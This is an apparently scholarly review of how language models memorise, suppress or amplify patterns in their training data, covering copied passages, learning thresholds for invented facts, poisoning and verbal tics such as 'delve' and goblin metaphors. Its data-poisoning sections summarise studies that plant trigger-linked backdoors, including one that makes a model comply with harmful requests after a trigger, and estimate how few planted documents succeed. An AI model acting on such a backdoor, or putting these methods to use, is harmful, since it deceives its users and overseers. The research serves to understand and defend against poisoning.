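| 16 | 50 tokens | 5,000 tokens | 2 |
| 32 | 3,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens | 46 |
| 64 | 5,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens | 131 |
| 128 | 7,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens | 248 |

The largest model reproduced 8,000 tokens without error from about half the passages that had 128 copies, although each passage made up only about 0.001% of the training data. No model reproduced even 50 tokens of a passage with fewer than eight copies. Doubling the copies from 32 to 64 nearly tripled the number of complete reproductions, but doubling them again to 128 did not quite double it. A single exponent can't describe the whole range, because growth must slow as the share of passages reproduced approaches 100%.

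These results come from favourable prompts. When the prompt started further into the passage, the models copied much less.

How well a model memorises a text depends on the size of the corpus and the model, as well as on the number of copies. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted book passages, invented biographies and test questions into the training data up to 256 times. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. With the same number of copies, the models generally memorised the text less well in the larger corpus, where its base rate was a fifth as high. The larger models needed fewer copies to memorise it.

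The timing of the copies also mattered. When the team inserted the text only in the first quarter of training, the final model had forgotten it. When they inserted it only in the last quarter, the model memorised more than when they spread the copies throughout training. Late text also seemed to have a large influence in the Pythia pronoun experiment. Two passages with the same base rate can therefore have very different output rates, depending on when they appear in training.

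A model can also learn from text that it can't recite. In *Hubble*, a single copy of a test question in the training data raised accuracy on three of the tests. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller corpus was measurably better at predicting Wikipedia passages it had seen four times, but it only began to copy passages exactly more often when it had seen them 16 times.

### Can training prevent copying?

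Developers can also change the training method to reduce copying. *Apertus* (2025) describes two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, trained with Goldfish loss. This method skips some tokens when training the model to predict text, using a fixed rule based on the 50 tokens before each one. The rule skips the same tokens in every exact copy of a passage, so the model is never trained to predict the whole passage.

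The developers inserted book passages up to 128 times and found that the models copied them no more than passages they had not seen. However, the corpus contained 15 trillion tokens, about 180 times as many as in Xu and colleagues' experiment, so 128 copies made up a smaller share of it than a single copy would have in the smaller corpus. The developers also inserted all the passages in the first 12 trillion tokens, which left the models plenty of time to forget them. Goldfish loss may have helped, but the passages' low frequency and early placement could explain much of the result.

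Of 10,672 test passages, the models closely reproduced only 22, all from canonical works such as the Bible and Shakespeare's plays, which also appear all over the web. Web copies often have different line breaks, so the rule skips different tokens in each copy, and the models can learn from one copy the tokens skipped in another.

### Why averages hide whole books

Fame also makes a large difference in ordinary models. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books. They gave each model 50 tokens of a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50, repeating this about every ten characters throughout the book.

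Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, but nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. About 91% of that book lay in passages the model would reproduce at least 1% of the time, and 43% in passages it would reproduce at least half the time. At the 1% threshold, the share was 25% for the older Llama 1 65B and 0.4% for Pythia 12B. For *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel, the share was below 0.4% for all three models.

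The team suspected that popular books would be easier to extract because other sources duplicate their text. If so, the result reflects the same steep dependence on repetition. But nobody outside Meta can count the copies in Llama 3.1's training data, so the study can't give an amplification ratio.

### How often should a model repeat a one-off sentence?

Most long passages in a corpus appear only once, and there is reason for a good model to give them less probability than their share of the corpus. The corpus is only a sample of the language, so any one-off sentence is there partly by luck, while many equally plausible sentences are missing.

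The Good–Turing estimate, a classic statistical method, corrects for this. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, use it to estimate how much of a language a sample has missed. If $N_m$ different passages each appear exactly $m$ times in a sample of $N$, the estimated true probability of each is

$$\frac{m+1}{N} \cdot \frac{N_{m+1}}{N_m}.$$

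Suppose a corpus has 100 times as many passages that appear once as passages that appear twice. The estimated true frequency of a one-off passage is then 2% of its frequency in the corpus. If the corpus also has 80% as many passages with eleven copies as with ten, the estimate for a ten-copy passage is 88% of its frequency in the corpus. A model that matched these estimates would write a given ten-copy passage 440 times as often as a given one-off passage.

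Much of the steepness that Kandpal and colleagues found could therefore be sensible generalisation. But this explanation assumes that copies occur independently, whereas web pages often copy one another. It also doesn't explain why the models generated even heavily repeated passages far less often than they appear in the data.

### Testing rare sentences in an artificial language

It is hard to check whether a model gives a new sentence the right probability, because nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence. LeBrun and colleagues solved this by making an artificial language. They trained a GPT-2-style model on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its output as the language, since they could calculate the exact probability of any sentence it might write. They then trained new models on a million of these sentences and tested them on 500,000 others. The error for a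 sentence $x$ was

$$\log p_M(x) - \log p_L(x),$$

where $p_M$ is the new model's probability and $p_L$ is the true one. A negative error means that the model underestimates the sentence.

The new models underestimated most valid sentences they had not seen, and the rarer the sentence, the larger the error. Some underestimation is unavoidable, because the average error over sentences drawn from the language is minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is negative for every imperfect model. Rare sentences also tend to be long, so small errors on each token have more chances to add up, but the errors on long sentences were larger than this alone would predict.

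For sentences in the training set, the error fell to about zero by the fifth pass, no matter how rare the sentence was. So the models could learn the right probabilities for rare sentences they had seen, but they didn't fully generalize to new ones.

As the team trained models on more fresh sentences, up to 30 million, the error on unseen sentences fell at first and then levelled off.

If a model gives some sentences too little probability, it must give others too much. To find out which, LeBrun and colleagues applied up to 30 random changes to each test sentence by swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens. The model gave too much probability to the heavily altered versions, most of which were malformed. The most common sentences did not receive this excess. In this experiment, models therefore suppressed rare but valid sentences and amplified malformed ones. Each malformed string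 was still very unlikely, but there are so many of them that small excesses can add up.

The models were also less accurate when the artificial language was more predictable. They may therefore be less accurate on natural language, which probably has more structure than the artificial one. Real text should also be harder to learn because it doesn't come from a model of the same design as the learner. But the largest learner was GPT-2 Large, and 30 million sentences is a tiny corpus by current standards, so the point at which the error levelled off may not apply to modern models.

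### Unseen text in larger models

More recent work has measured the probabilities that much larger models give to unseen text, although the true probabilities are unknown. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, tested OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from articles written after its training cutoff. After a 50-token prompt, greedy decoding reproduced the next 50 tokens for 0.74% of the training passages and only one of the newer passages, which turned out to have been in the training data.

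Short matches are much weaker evidence of memory. For the next 10 tokens, the match rates were 7.5% for training passages and about 1.8% for new ones, so about a quarter of the apparent copying could be due to ordinary predictability. The 100-character passages that Kandpal and colleagues counted fall between these two lengths, so their counts may include some predictable phrases.

The 2026 study also compared books in Llama 3.1 70B's training data with newer books by the same authors. After the team removed quotations from older works, no 50-token passage in the newer books had a probability above about $10^{-21}$. The model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, in the sense that this share of the book lay in passages more probable than any in the author's newer book. But only 12.3% of the book lay in passages that the model would almost certainly reproduce within 100,000 attempts.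 A passage with a probability of $10^{-21}$ would take about $3 \times 10^{21}$ attempts. Training can therefore make a passage much more likely but still too improbable to appear in practice.

These probabilities can't show whether large models still underestimate rare, valid sentences, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Cao and colleagues found that long generated texts grow less and less predictable, and that scale barely helps. We would expect this if models keep giving some probability to malformed continuations. But a model that spreads its probability too widely should produce too much variety, and Wu and Farnia found too little in short continuations. A more direct test would be to repeat LeBrun and colleagues' experiment with a modern model as the source of the artificial language.

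## How a small share of the data is ignored or learned

Pretraining corpora usually combine a huge amount of web text with much smaller, carefully chosen sources. Wikipedia, for example, supplies less than 0.1% of the tokens for OLMo 2. The results of two 2025 studies seem to conflict on how much a model learns from a small share of its data. In one, a model learned almost nothing about 1.28 million invented people, although their biographies made up 30% of its training data. In the other, 250 planted documents, less than a thousandth of a percent of the data, changed the behaviour of a 13-billion-parameter model.

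Neither case can involve amplification, because the matched base rate is already 100%. The biographies always give the same person the same birthplace, and the planted documents always follow a trigger phrase with the same kind of text. The two cases differ in how close the models come to 100%.

### Invented biographies in web text

For *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) created biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer. They reworded and reordered the sentences every time a biography appeared, so the models had to learn facts rather than copy a passage. They then trained models with the Pythia architecture on a mix of these biographies and educational web pages. To test recall, they gave a model the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace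 is", and checked whether greedy decoding completed it correctly.

A 410-million-parameter model trained on 32 billion tokens recalled less than 0.5% of the facts at mixing ratios of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, but about 80% at 0.4. A 70-million-parameter model trained with 320,000 biographies improved more gradually as the ratio rose. It recalled 0.8% at 0.25, 7% at 0.3, 40% at 0.4 and 58% at 0.45.

Longer training barely helped. At a ratio of 0.2, recall stayed near zero even when the 410-million model was trained four times as long, with about 200 exposures to each biography. The 70-million model still recalled almost nothing after about 3,000 exposures. Too few exposures can't explain these failures, because at a ratio of 0.4 the 410-million model learned the biographies after only about 100 exposures to each.

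Models trained at ratios of 0.1 to 0.3 apparently learned the lists of possible cities, universities and employers, but not which entries belonged to which person. They were right about as often as random picks from those lists would be, while a model trained without biographies got none of the answers right. They may also have mirrored how often each city appears in the biographies.

A mixing ratio of 0.2 or 0.4 is far above the share of any rare content, but each individual biography is very rare. Gu and colleagues also used fewer biographies at the same ratio, so each one was repeated more often. The table gives results for the 410-million-parameter model after training on 32 billion tokens.

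| Biographies | Mixing ratio | Each biography's share of tokens | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,280,000 | 0.4 | 1 in 3.2 million | about 80% |
| 640,000 | 0.2 | 1 in 3.2 million | 37.5% |
| 720,000 | 0.2 | 1 in 3.6 million | 39.8% |
| 800,000 | 0.2 | 1 in 4.0 million | 1.2% |
| 1,280,000 | 0.3 | 1 in 4.3 million | 0.5% |
| 1,280,000 | 0.2 | 1 in 6.4 million | 0.4% |

Discarding 44% of the biographies raised recall from chance level to 40%. The threshold for recall is between 1 in 4 million and 1 in 3.6 million tokens for each biography, regardless of the whole source's share. Above the threshold, other factors also affect recall, since the same share per biography led to 80% recall in one run and 37.5% in another.

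### Why a model would ignore a whole source

The 410-million-parameter model probably had enough capacity to store the biographies but used it for other things. Each biography contains about 46 bits of information besides the name, so all 1.28 million need about 58 million bits. Gu and colleagues cite an estimate that models can store about two bits per parameter, or about 820 million bits for this model.

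Gu and colleagues compare training to filling a knapsack with the most valuable items. Suppose a fact comes up once in a million predictions. Storing one bit of it lowers the loss by one bit each time it comes up, or by a millionth of a bit per prediction on average. If the same capacity could store a pattern in web text that lowers the loss by two millionths of a bit per prediction, the model reduces its loss more by learning the pattern instead.

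Web text contains a very large number of such patterns, some more useful to learn than others. A small model fills its capacity with patterns that are more useful than a biographical fact. A larger model has capacity left after learning those patterns, so it stores the fact too. Because all the biographies are equally common, they become worth storing at about the same model size, so recall jumps.

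The argument also predicts how the threshold changes with model size. Suppose a model with capacity $M$ has a loss of $C + AM^{-\alpha}$ on web text. One more unit of capacity then reduces that loss by $\alpha A M^{-\alpha-1}$. A fact is worth storing only if its frequency in the training data is above a threshold proportional to this saving:

$$f_{\text{threshold}} \propto \frac{1}{M^{\alpha+1}}.$$

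The team tested this with 10,000 biographies, some much more common than others, that together made up only 1% of the training data. The models learned the common ones and missed the rare ones. The minimum frequency at which a model learned a biography was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power of 1.15, close to the predicted exponent of 1.28. At the measured rate, a model ten times as large can learn facts that are about 14 times as rare.

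This theory describes the best use of limited capacity, but not how training arrives at it. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) propose a mechanism in *Why Larger Models Learn More*. They trained small networks on a mixture of simple tasks, with long gaps between appearances of the rarest one. Narrow networks learned a little of the rare task each time it appeared, then lost it as training on the common tasks overwrote it. Wide networks kept what they had learned and built on it, because they had already mastered the common tasks and further training on those changed them little.

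Huang and colleagues also inserted new tasks into Dolma and trained OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. Only the larger models learned the tasks that were both rare and complex.

### Facts from Wikipedia

Real facts vary in frequency and difficulty, so Gu and colleagues expect less abrupt jumps in real sources. They looked for thresholds in existing models using PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about subjects with Wikipedia articles. They used each article's monthly page views to estimate roughly how often the web mentions the subject. For each model, they found the number of page views above which it answered 60% of the questions correctly.

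In the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, this threshold generally fell as models grew, roughly following a power law. But the relationship is loose. When the team used it to estimate GPT-4's size, the 95% confidence interval ran from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion parameters.

They also continued training a 410-million-parameter Pythia model on a mixture in which 10% of the tokens came from Wikipedia biographies of about 275,000 people. Including the biographies of only half of these people quadrupled the number of facts the model learned. Adding very short summaries, which state each fact in fewer tokens and so allow more repetitions, increased the number of facts learned by up to 20 times.

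*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) found no sharp threshold. Its 360-million-parameter models learned invented facts quickly over the first 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000. The study used multiple-choice questions, which can detect partial knowledge that Gu's exact-answer test would miss.

### What 250 planted documents can teach

One finding from research on data poisoning, in which someone plants text in a corpus to change a model's behaviour, seems to contradict Gu's. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted documents that linked a trigger phrase to meaningless text. If the poisoning worked, the model would write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

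They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens per parameter. Each corpus contained 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random positions. They trained 72 models in total, including repeats and variations in the amount of clean data.

Models of every size learned the response from 250 documents but not from 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, a share about 22 times smaller.

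Varying the amount of clean data helps to separate the effect of the number of documents from the effect of their share of the data. The team trained some 600-million-parameter models on half the usual amount of data and others on twice as much. In the smaller dataset, 100 documents amount to one per 60 million tokens, while 250 documents in the larger one amount to one per 96 million. Only the 250 documents worked, even though they made up a smaller share of the data.

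Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with other behaviours. They continued training a partly trained Pythia model to switch from English to German after a trigger. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, varying the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. In both cases, success depended mainly on how many planted examples the model had seen.

Further training on clean text slowly weakened the switch to German, at a rate that depended on how the team had distributed the planted text. The team did not test whether a response learned in pretraining survives realistic post-training, and more complex behaviours may need more examples. The largest corpus had 260 billion tokens, so it is unknown whether 250 documents would still be enough for a model like Apertus, which trained on 15 trillion.

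### How both findings can be true

The most obvious difference is how much the models had to learn. The trigger requires one association, while 1.28 million biographies contain 6.4 million separate facts. A single association takes up little capacity, and ordinary text doesn't contradict it because the trigger appears nowhere else. This explanation is a conjecture, but it could be tested by planting many thousands of triggers, each with its own response, and checking whether 250 documents per trigger are still enough.

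Gu and colleagues' experiments give it some support. Their models learned the lists of cities and employers at mixing ratios too low to learn about individual people. In another experiment, a 70-million-parameter model learned to pick the largest of 30 numbers with 60% accuracy, although examples of this task made up less than 0.01% of its training tokens. Like the trigger response, this task requires learning one procedure rather than a large set of facts. But models learned it only above a certain mixing ratio and model size, so simple behaviours may still have thresholds, though much lower ones.

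The two studies also look less contradictory if we compare how often each item appeared in training. At a ratio of 0.4, a given biography appeared about once every 320 million tokens for Gu's 410-million-parameter model. The trigger appeared about once every 48 million tokens for Souly's 600-million-parameter model, but only about once every billion for Souly's 13-billion-parameter model. By Gu's power law, however, a 13-billion-parameter model should have a threshold about 50 times lower than the 410-million-parameter model's. If the law applies to triggers at all, 250 documents are well above the threshold for both of Souly's models.

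A threshold based on share can even predict a nearly constant count. In Souly's main experiments, the amount of data grew in proportion to model size. The number of examples needed, $n$, is the threshold share multiplied by the number of tokens, so with Gu's measured exponent

$$n \propto M^{-1.15} \times M = M^{-0.15}.$$

Between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the number needed would fall by only about 37%, while the data grows 22-fold. Souly's main result is therefore compatible with a threshold share of the data that falls as models grow.

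This can't be the whole explanation, because the number of examples also mattered more than their share of the data when Souly's team kept the model size fixed. A plausible combined explanation is that a model needs a minimum number of examples to learn an association, and then needs to see it often enough to retain it. The fading that Souly's team observed and the forgetting in Huang's narrow networks both fit this idea, but neither study tests it directly.

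### Further evidence on count and share

The strongest evidence that a text's share of the data matters comes from *Hubble*, in which models memorised a text less well when the same number of copies was spread through a larger corpus. In the same experiment, Wei and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter model could supply a missing detail from an invented biography with almost perfect accuracy after training on 100 billion tokens that included 16 copies of it. At one copy per 6 billion tokens, the biography was nearly 20 times rarer than those that Gu's 410-million-parameter model learned at a ratio of 0.4. However, the test was easier because the prompt included other details from the biography. Accuracy was much lower when the prompt gave only the person's name.

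Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) give evidence that the number of occurrences in the training data matters, in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*. They studied when a single linear formula could describe how a model gets from one item in a relation to the other, such as from a musician to their instrument. Models that represent a relation this way also tend to recall its facts well. Such a formula appeared reliably once the pairs in a relation had occurred together about 2,000 times on average for OLMo 7B, and about 4,400 times for the smaller OLMo 1B.

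The threshold was about the same after 41 billion tokens of training as after 2 trillion, even though 2,000 occurrences are about 50 times as large a share of the text at the earlier point. This is a correlation, since Merullo and colleagues did not change the data.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted text favouring one of two rival brands, without any trigger. They measured how often a model gave statements favouring that brand a higher probability. The table shows the increase, in percentage points, over a clean model of the same size. The number of planted tokens, in brackets, is the planted share multiplied by the length of training, which was about 40 tokens per parameter.

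| Planted share of tokens | 65 million parameters | 260 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 3.0 (26,000) | 6.5 (104,000) | 11.2 (520,000) |
| 0.01% | 9.5 (260,000) | 15.1 (1.0 million) | 18.7 (5.2 million) |
| 0.1% | 18.6 (2.6 million) | 19.6 (10.4 million) | 19.0 (52 million) |

The number of planted tokens predicts a model's shift better than their share of the training data does. At the lowest share, the largest model shifted almost four times as much as the smallest, but it also saw 20 times as much planted text, so the larger shift may not mean it was more susceptible. About 260,000 planted tokens moved the smallest model by 9.5 points, and 520,000 moved the largest by 11.2, although the largest model's planted share was a tenth of the smallest's. The effect levelled off at around 20 points in every model.

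Supervised tuning on clean examples removed much of this preference, especially in the larger models. For the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the shift fell to between 2.3 and 3.3 points at all three shares. Like the stereotype tests on Pythia, this comparison can't give an amplification ratio.

The number of corrupted examples is less useful for predicting general damage. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted part of the training data and measured how well models predicted clean text. The damage grew roughly as a power of the corrupted share. The exponent changed with model size and training time, so the share alone doesn't determine the damage either.

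### When clean data makes a trigger work

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which adding clean examples strengthens the effect of the planted ones. Adding clean examples would change nothing if only the number of planted examples mattered, and would weaken the effect if only their share mattered. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 lists of numbers, written by a copy of the same model that had been told to answer only in German. Earlier research had shown that a model can pick up a trait from such text even when the text doesn't display it. Every request for these lists came from a user called Michael.

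After this training, the model never answered ordinary questions in German. When the team added 100,000 lists for other users, written without the German instruction, the model answered in German 72% of the time if a question mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. More training on the original 5,000 lists had no such effect.

With the total fixed at 30,000 examples, the rate of German answers was 0% with no planted examples, 59% when they made up 30% of the data, and 0% when they made up all of it. The number of planted examples still mattered in a similar experiment with Gemma 3 4B and a different trait, where 600 planted examples produced the trait in 77% of answers after the trigger, while 100 in a training set of the same size produced it in 8%.

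Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean examples help the model link the German trait to Michael's name. When every request for numbers comes from Michael, the data doesn't show whether the trait goes with him or with number lists. Training then tends to link it to the lists, so it doesn't appear in answers to other questions. When other users also request numbers and get lists without the trait, only the name predicts it. The clean examples worked best when they closely resembled the planted ones. In an image classifier, adding correctly labelled digits without a trigger patch also made the patch more effective, so the effect doesn't depend on hidden traits in number lists.

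Contrast isn't always necessary. In one run, Gemma learned to answer in German 74% of the time from 100,000 planted examples and no clean ones. The ordinary text in pretraining corpora may provide this contrast, which could help explain why Souly's planted documents worked at such small shares. However, Clarke and colleagues tested only fine-tuning and a small image classifier.

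## Verbal habits such as "delve", headings and goblins

Many readers can now recognise habits of AI writing, such as headings in short answers or the phrase "delve into". Measured against whole training corpora, these habits have much larger amplification ratios than stereotypes or toxic text. In *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, Rohan Mahapatra compared how often 24 features of style appear in the writing of 13 models and in training text. On average, "delve into" appeared in the models' writing at about 37 times its rate in the training text, and headings at about 169 times theirs. Semicolons appeared at only 3.2% of their rate in the training text.

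Each model wrote 1,000 texts in response to 15 essay prompts. Mahapatra took the base rates from samples of 100,000 documents, or roughly 30 million tokens. The samples came from Dolma for the two OLMo models and from the Pile for all the others, including models whose real training data is private.

| Feature | Pile, per million tokens | Dolma, per million tokens | Average amplification ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
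| Headings | 340 | 0.42 | 169 |
| "In conclusion" | 14 | 4.6 | 50 |
| "Delve into" | 0.6 | 4.2 | 37 |
| Bullet points | 1,120 | 89 | 31 |
| Numbered lists | 580 | 270 | 19 |
| "However" at the start of a sentence | 54 | 64 | 3.3 |
| Em dashes | 380 | 740 | 0.18 |
| Semicolons | 8,760 | 1,400 | 0.03 |

The average for headings comes almost entirely from one model. OLMo 1B Instruct had a ratio of 2,097, while the other twelve models averaged about 8. Its ratio also depends on the choice of corpus. The Dolma sample contained only about 13 headings, probably because the software that extracted text from web pages dropped most of the formatting. The rate in the Pile is about 800 times as high, which would give the same model a ratio of 2.6. The Pile's rate may be too high, though, because the symbol that marks a heading also marks comments in some programming languages.

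Computer code probably affects the result for semicolons too, since many programming languages use them to end a line. With Dolma's rate as the baseline for every model, the average ratio would rise from 0.03 to between 0.11 and 0.15. The models still seem to suppress semicolons, but much less than the 0.03 ratio suggests.

The base rate for "delve into" is estimated from about 18 occurrences in the Pile sample. Llama 3.1 8B, a base model, has the highest ratio, 178. Its training data is private and more recent than the Pile, which dates from before ChatGPT. If that newer data included a lot of AI writing, some of the apparent amplification could be mirroring.

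### Essays have more headings than most text

All 15 prompts are requests to discuss a serious topic, such as climate change or the ethics of genetic engineering. Explanatory writing has more headings and lists than fiction or casual conversation, so a model that mirrors its training text should use more of them when it explains something. Mahapatra calls this mismatch context shift, and a matched base rate corrects for it.

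Context shift can also lower a ratio. The words "sorry" and "apologize" had an average ratio of 0.005, presumably because essays about renewable energy rarely contain apologies.

Mahapatra proposes that some features also reinforce themselves, because a text with one heading is likely to get more. The training documents follow the same pattern, so a model that mirrored them would too. Self-reinforcement adds to the amplification only if the model is more likely than comparable human writers to start using headings, or keeps using them for longer.

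Counting the features in training essays alone would show how much amplification remains after accounting for context shift, but the study didn't do this. Pythia 410M offers a hint, because it is a base model that was actually trained on the Pile. Given the same prompts, its average ratio was 1.13 and its largest was about 6. Context shift alone may therefore have a modest effect, although such a small model may also be bad at recognising that a prompt calls for an essay.

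### Does post-training add to these habits?

Mahapatra concludes that post-training doesn't cause the distinctive AI style, because four base models did not differ significantly from their instruction-tuned versions.

| Model | Average ratio, base | Average ratio, tuned | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 8.1 | 104.6 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.0 | 10.9 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4 | 10.6 | 0.89 |
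| Mistral 7B | 2.9 | 7.0 | 0.46 |

The average rose in three of the four pairs, and for OLMo it rose thirteenfold. A p-value of 0.26 doesn't show that this rise is unimportant, because a comparison of averages has very little power when one feature dominates. If post-training raised the ratio for headings and left the other 23 features unchanged, a paired t-test would give a statistic of exactly 1 and a p-value of about 0.33, however large the rise. This is because a larger rise increases the average change and the estimated noise by the same factor. OLMo's result is close to this case, since headings account for most of its rise.

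The one pair that fell is no better as evidence, because "delve into" alone made up more than half of the Llama 3.1 8B base model's total. The average is therefore a poor guide to the other features.

*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) compared one of these pairs, Llama 3.2 3B and its tuned version, by having each model continue 9,853 biomedical abstracts from 2020, starting at the halfway point. The base model used the verb "underscore" about 4 times per million words, and the tuned model used it 125 times. "Nuanced" had the largest relative increase, from 0.6 to 51 per million, but this 84-fold rise is very imprecise because the base model used the word only once or twice.

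The real second halves of the abstracts provide a matched base rate. Juzek and Ward found 814 words that the tuned model used significantly more often than the base model did, and it used 813 of those significantly more often than the humans had. Context shift can't explain this, because the models and the humans were continuing the same abstracts. For this model, post-training clearly added to the overuse of particular words.

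### Where "delve" comes from

The tuned Llama model differs from the base model in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show which part of post-training is responsible. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) had already looked for the source of 21 words that ChatGPT overused and that had suddenly become more common in biomedical abstracts. The words were far less common in every public collection Juzek and Ward searched, including Wikipedia and abstracts from physics and computer science, than in ChatGPT's writing. They also tested a popular theory that "delve" came from the English of the workers who rate chatbots' answers, for example in Nigeria. They searched texts from many varieties of English and found none in which the words were especially common, although most of the samples had only about a million words.

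They then measured how predictable human abstracts and ChatGPT's rewrites of them were to Llama 2, with lower scores meaning more predictable. For the base model, the two sets were about equally predictable, at 1.62 for the human abstracts and 1.63 for the rewrites. For the chat model, the rewrites were more predictable, at 0.89 compared with 1.05. This points to post-training, but the two sets of abstracts differed in more than the 21 words.

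Supervised tuning can create a verbal habit on its own. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) traced the stock formula that chatbots use to deny being conscious through the training data of two model families. The formula was almost absent from the pretraining text but common in the much smaller set of example dialogues used for supervised tuning. A model that mirrors its tuning data will therefore seem to amplify the formula enormously if researchers compare its output only with the pretraining text.

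For "delve" and similar words, Juzek and Ward suspect that preference data is the cause instead. Raters in a hurry may treat certain words as signs of quality, and training then rewards the model for using them. In their first experiment, 201 participants in India slightly preferred abstracts without the overused words, but the difference could have been chance. They significantly disliked abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence, perhaps because they already associated it with AI.

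The 2025 experiment was larger and used more natural examples. Juzek and Ward had the tuned Llama model write hundreds of versions of each abstract, then paired a version that had many of its favoured words with one of similar length that had few. They recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, to resemble the workforce that rates chatbots' answers. After they excluded nearly half of these people, mainly for failing attention checks, 4,039 ratings remained. Raters chose the version with more favoured words 52.4% of the time. This preference was real but slight, and it didn't extend to every word. When that version included "nuanced", the word whose use had risen most, raters chose it only 46.6% of the time.

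Models overuse different words in other kinds of writing. In the news writing studied in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026), "emphasize" appeared 16 times in the human text and 5,180 times in the machine text. *Antislop* (2025) found that "flickered" was among the 120 most overused words for 66 of 67 models. These comparisons are with human writing rather than the models' training data, but such similar habits across models suggest similar causes. The developers may have used similar raters or trained their models on one another's output.

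It is less clear how far all this applies to the latest models. In *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence up to October 2026 and found few comparable measurements of new releases. Some users complained of repetitive phrasing, while others reported clearer prose than before.

### How a slight preference becomes a strong habit

A preference of 52.4% seems far too weak to make a word 30 times as common, but preference training doesn't aim to reproduce the raters' percentages. It rewards the model for producing preferred answers and penalises it for moving away from the model it started from. Take two possible answers, A and B, and suppose that a share $w$ of raters prefers A. If training reaches its optimum, the odds of A become

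$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \frac{P_{\text{start}}(A)}{P_{\text{start}}(B)} \times \left(\frac{w}{1-w}\right)^{1/\beta},$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the starting model gives A a probability of 1%. With $\beta = 0.1$, a common choice, this rises to 2.6% if 52.4% of raters prefer A, to 37% if 60% do, and to 98% if 70% do. So the model can amplify a rare answer almost a hundredfold and nearly eliminate an alternative that 30% of raters preferred. These figures are for the optimum, which real training usually doesn't reach. They also apply to whole answers, so they can't be used to predict the rate of a single word.

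The result also depends on the starting model. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) analyses the case where $\beta = 1$. If the starting model gives A 99% of the probability and the raters are evenly split, A stays at 99%. Training cannot introduce B if the starting model never produces it, however strongly raters prefer it. The paper calls the loss of a minority option "preference collapse", and its experiments with two small models, Llama 2 7B and OPT 1.3B, showed it.

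A reward for a few answers can also change a word's frequency everywhere. *ECHO* (2026) studies models that start repeating a narrow vocabulary after preference training. The cause was a shift in the model's internal state that was the same at every position in the text and for both preferred and rejected answers. Preference training compares the two answers, so a shift that affects both equally barely changes the loss. The models could still rank answers accurately while their writing deteriorated, and runs with higher ranking accuracy tended to get lower scores from an outside judge (a correlation of −0.78).

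### How OpenAI's models came to mention goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes in unusual detail how a reward can create a verbal habit. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar, so OpenAI began to look for verbal tics. A safety researcher had noticed a few goblins and gremlins in the model's metaphors and asked for the check to include them. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and its use of "gremlin" by 52%, but these increases didn't seem alarming at the time.

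The creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and a new investigation found that they were concentrated in responses from "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. The model's instructions for this personality were to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so the rate of mentions per response was about 78 times as high with Nerdy as without it.

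The instructions for the Nerdy personality could explain part of this, but mentions of goblins had also been increasing from one model to the next. OpenAI therefore examined the reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers and receives rewards for good ones. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out, giving higher scores to the answers that mentioned the creatures in 76.2% of the datasets audited.

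The model received this reward only when it had the Nerdy instructions, but as training went on, its mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without the instructions as with them. We would expect this from a shared shift like the one in *ECHO*, because adding a constant to a rare word's raw score multiplies its probability by about the same factor in every context. This explanation is a conjecture, since OpenAI did not report looking for such a shift and *ECHO* studied a different kind of training.

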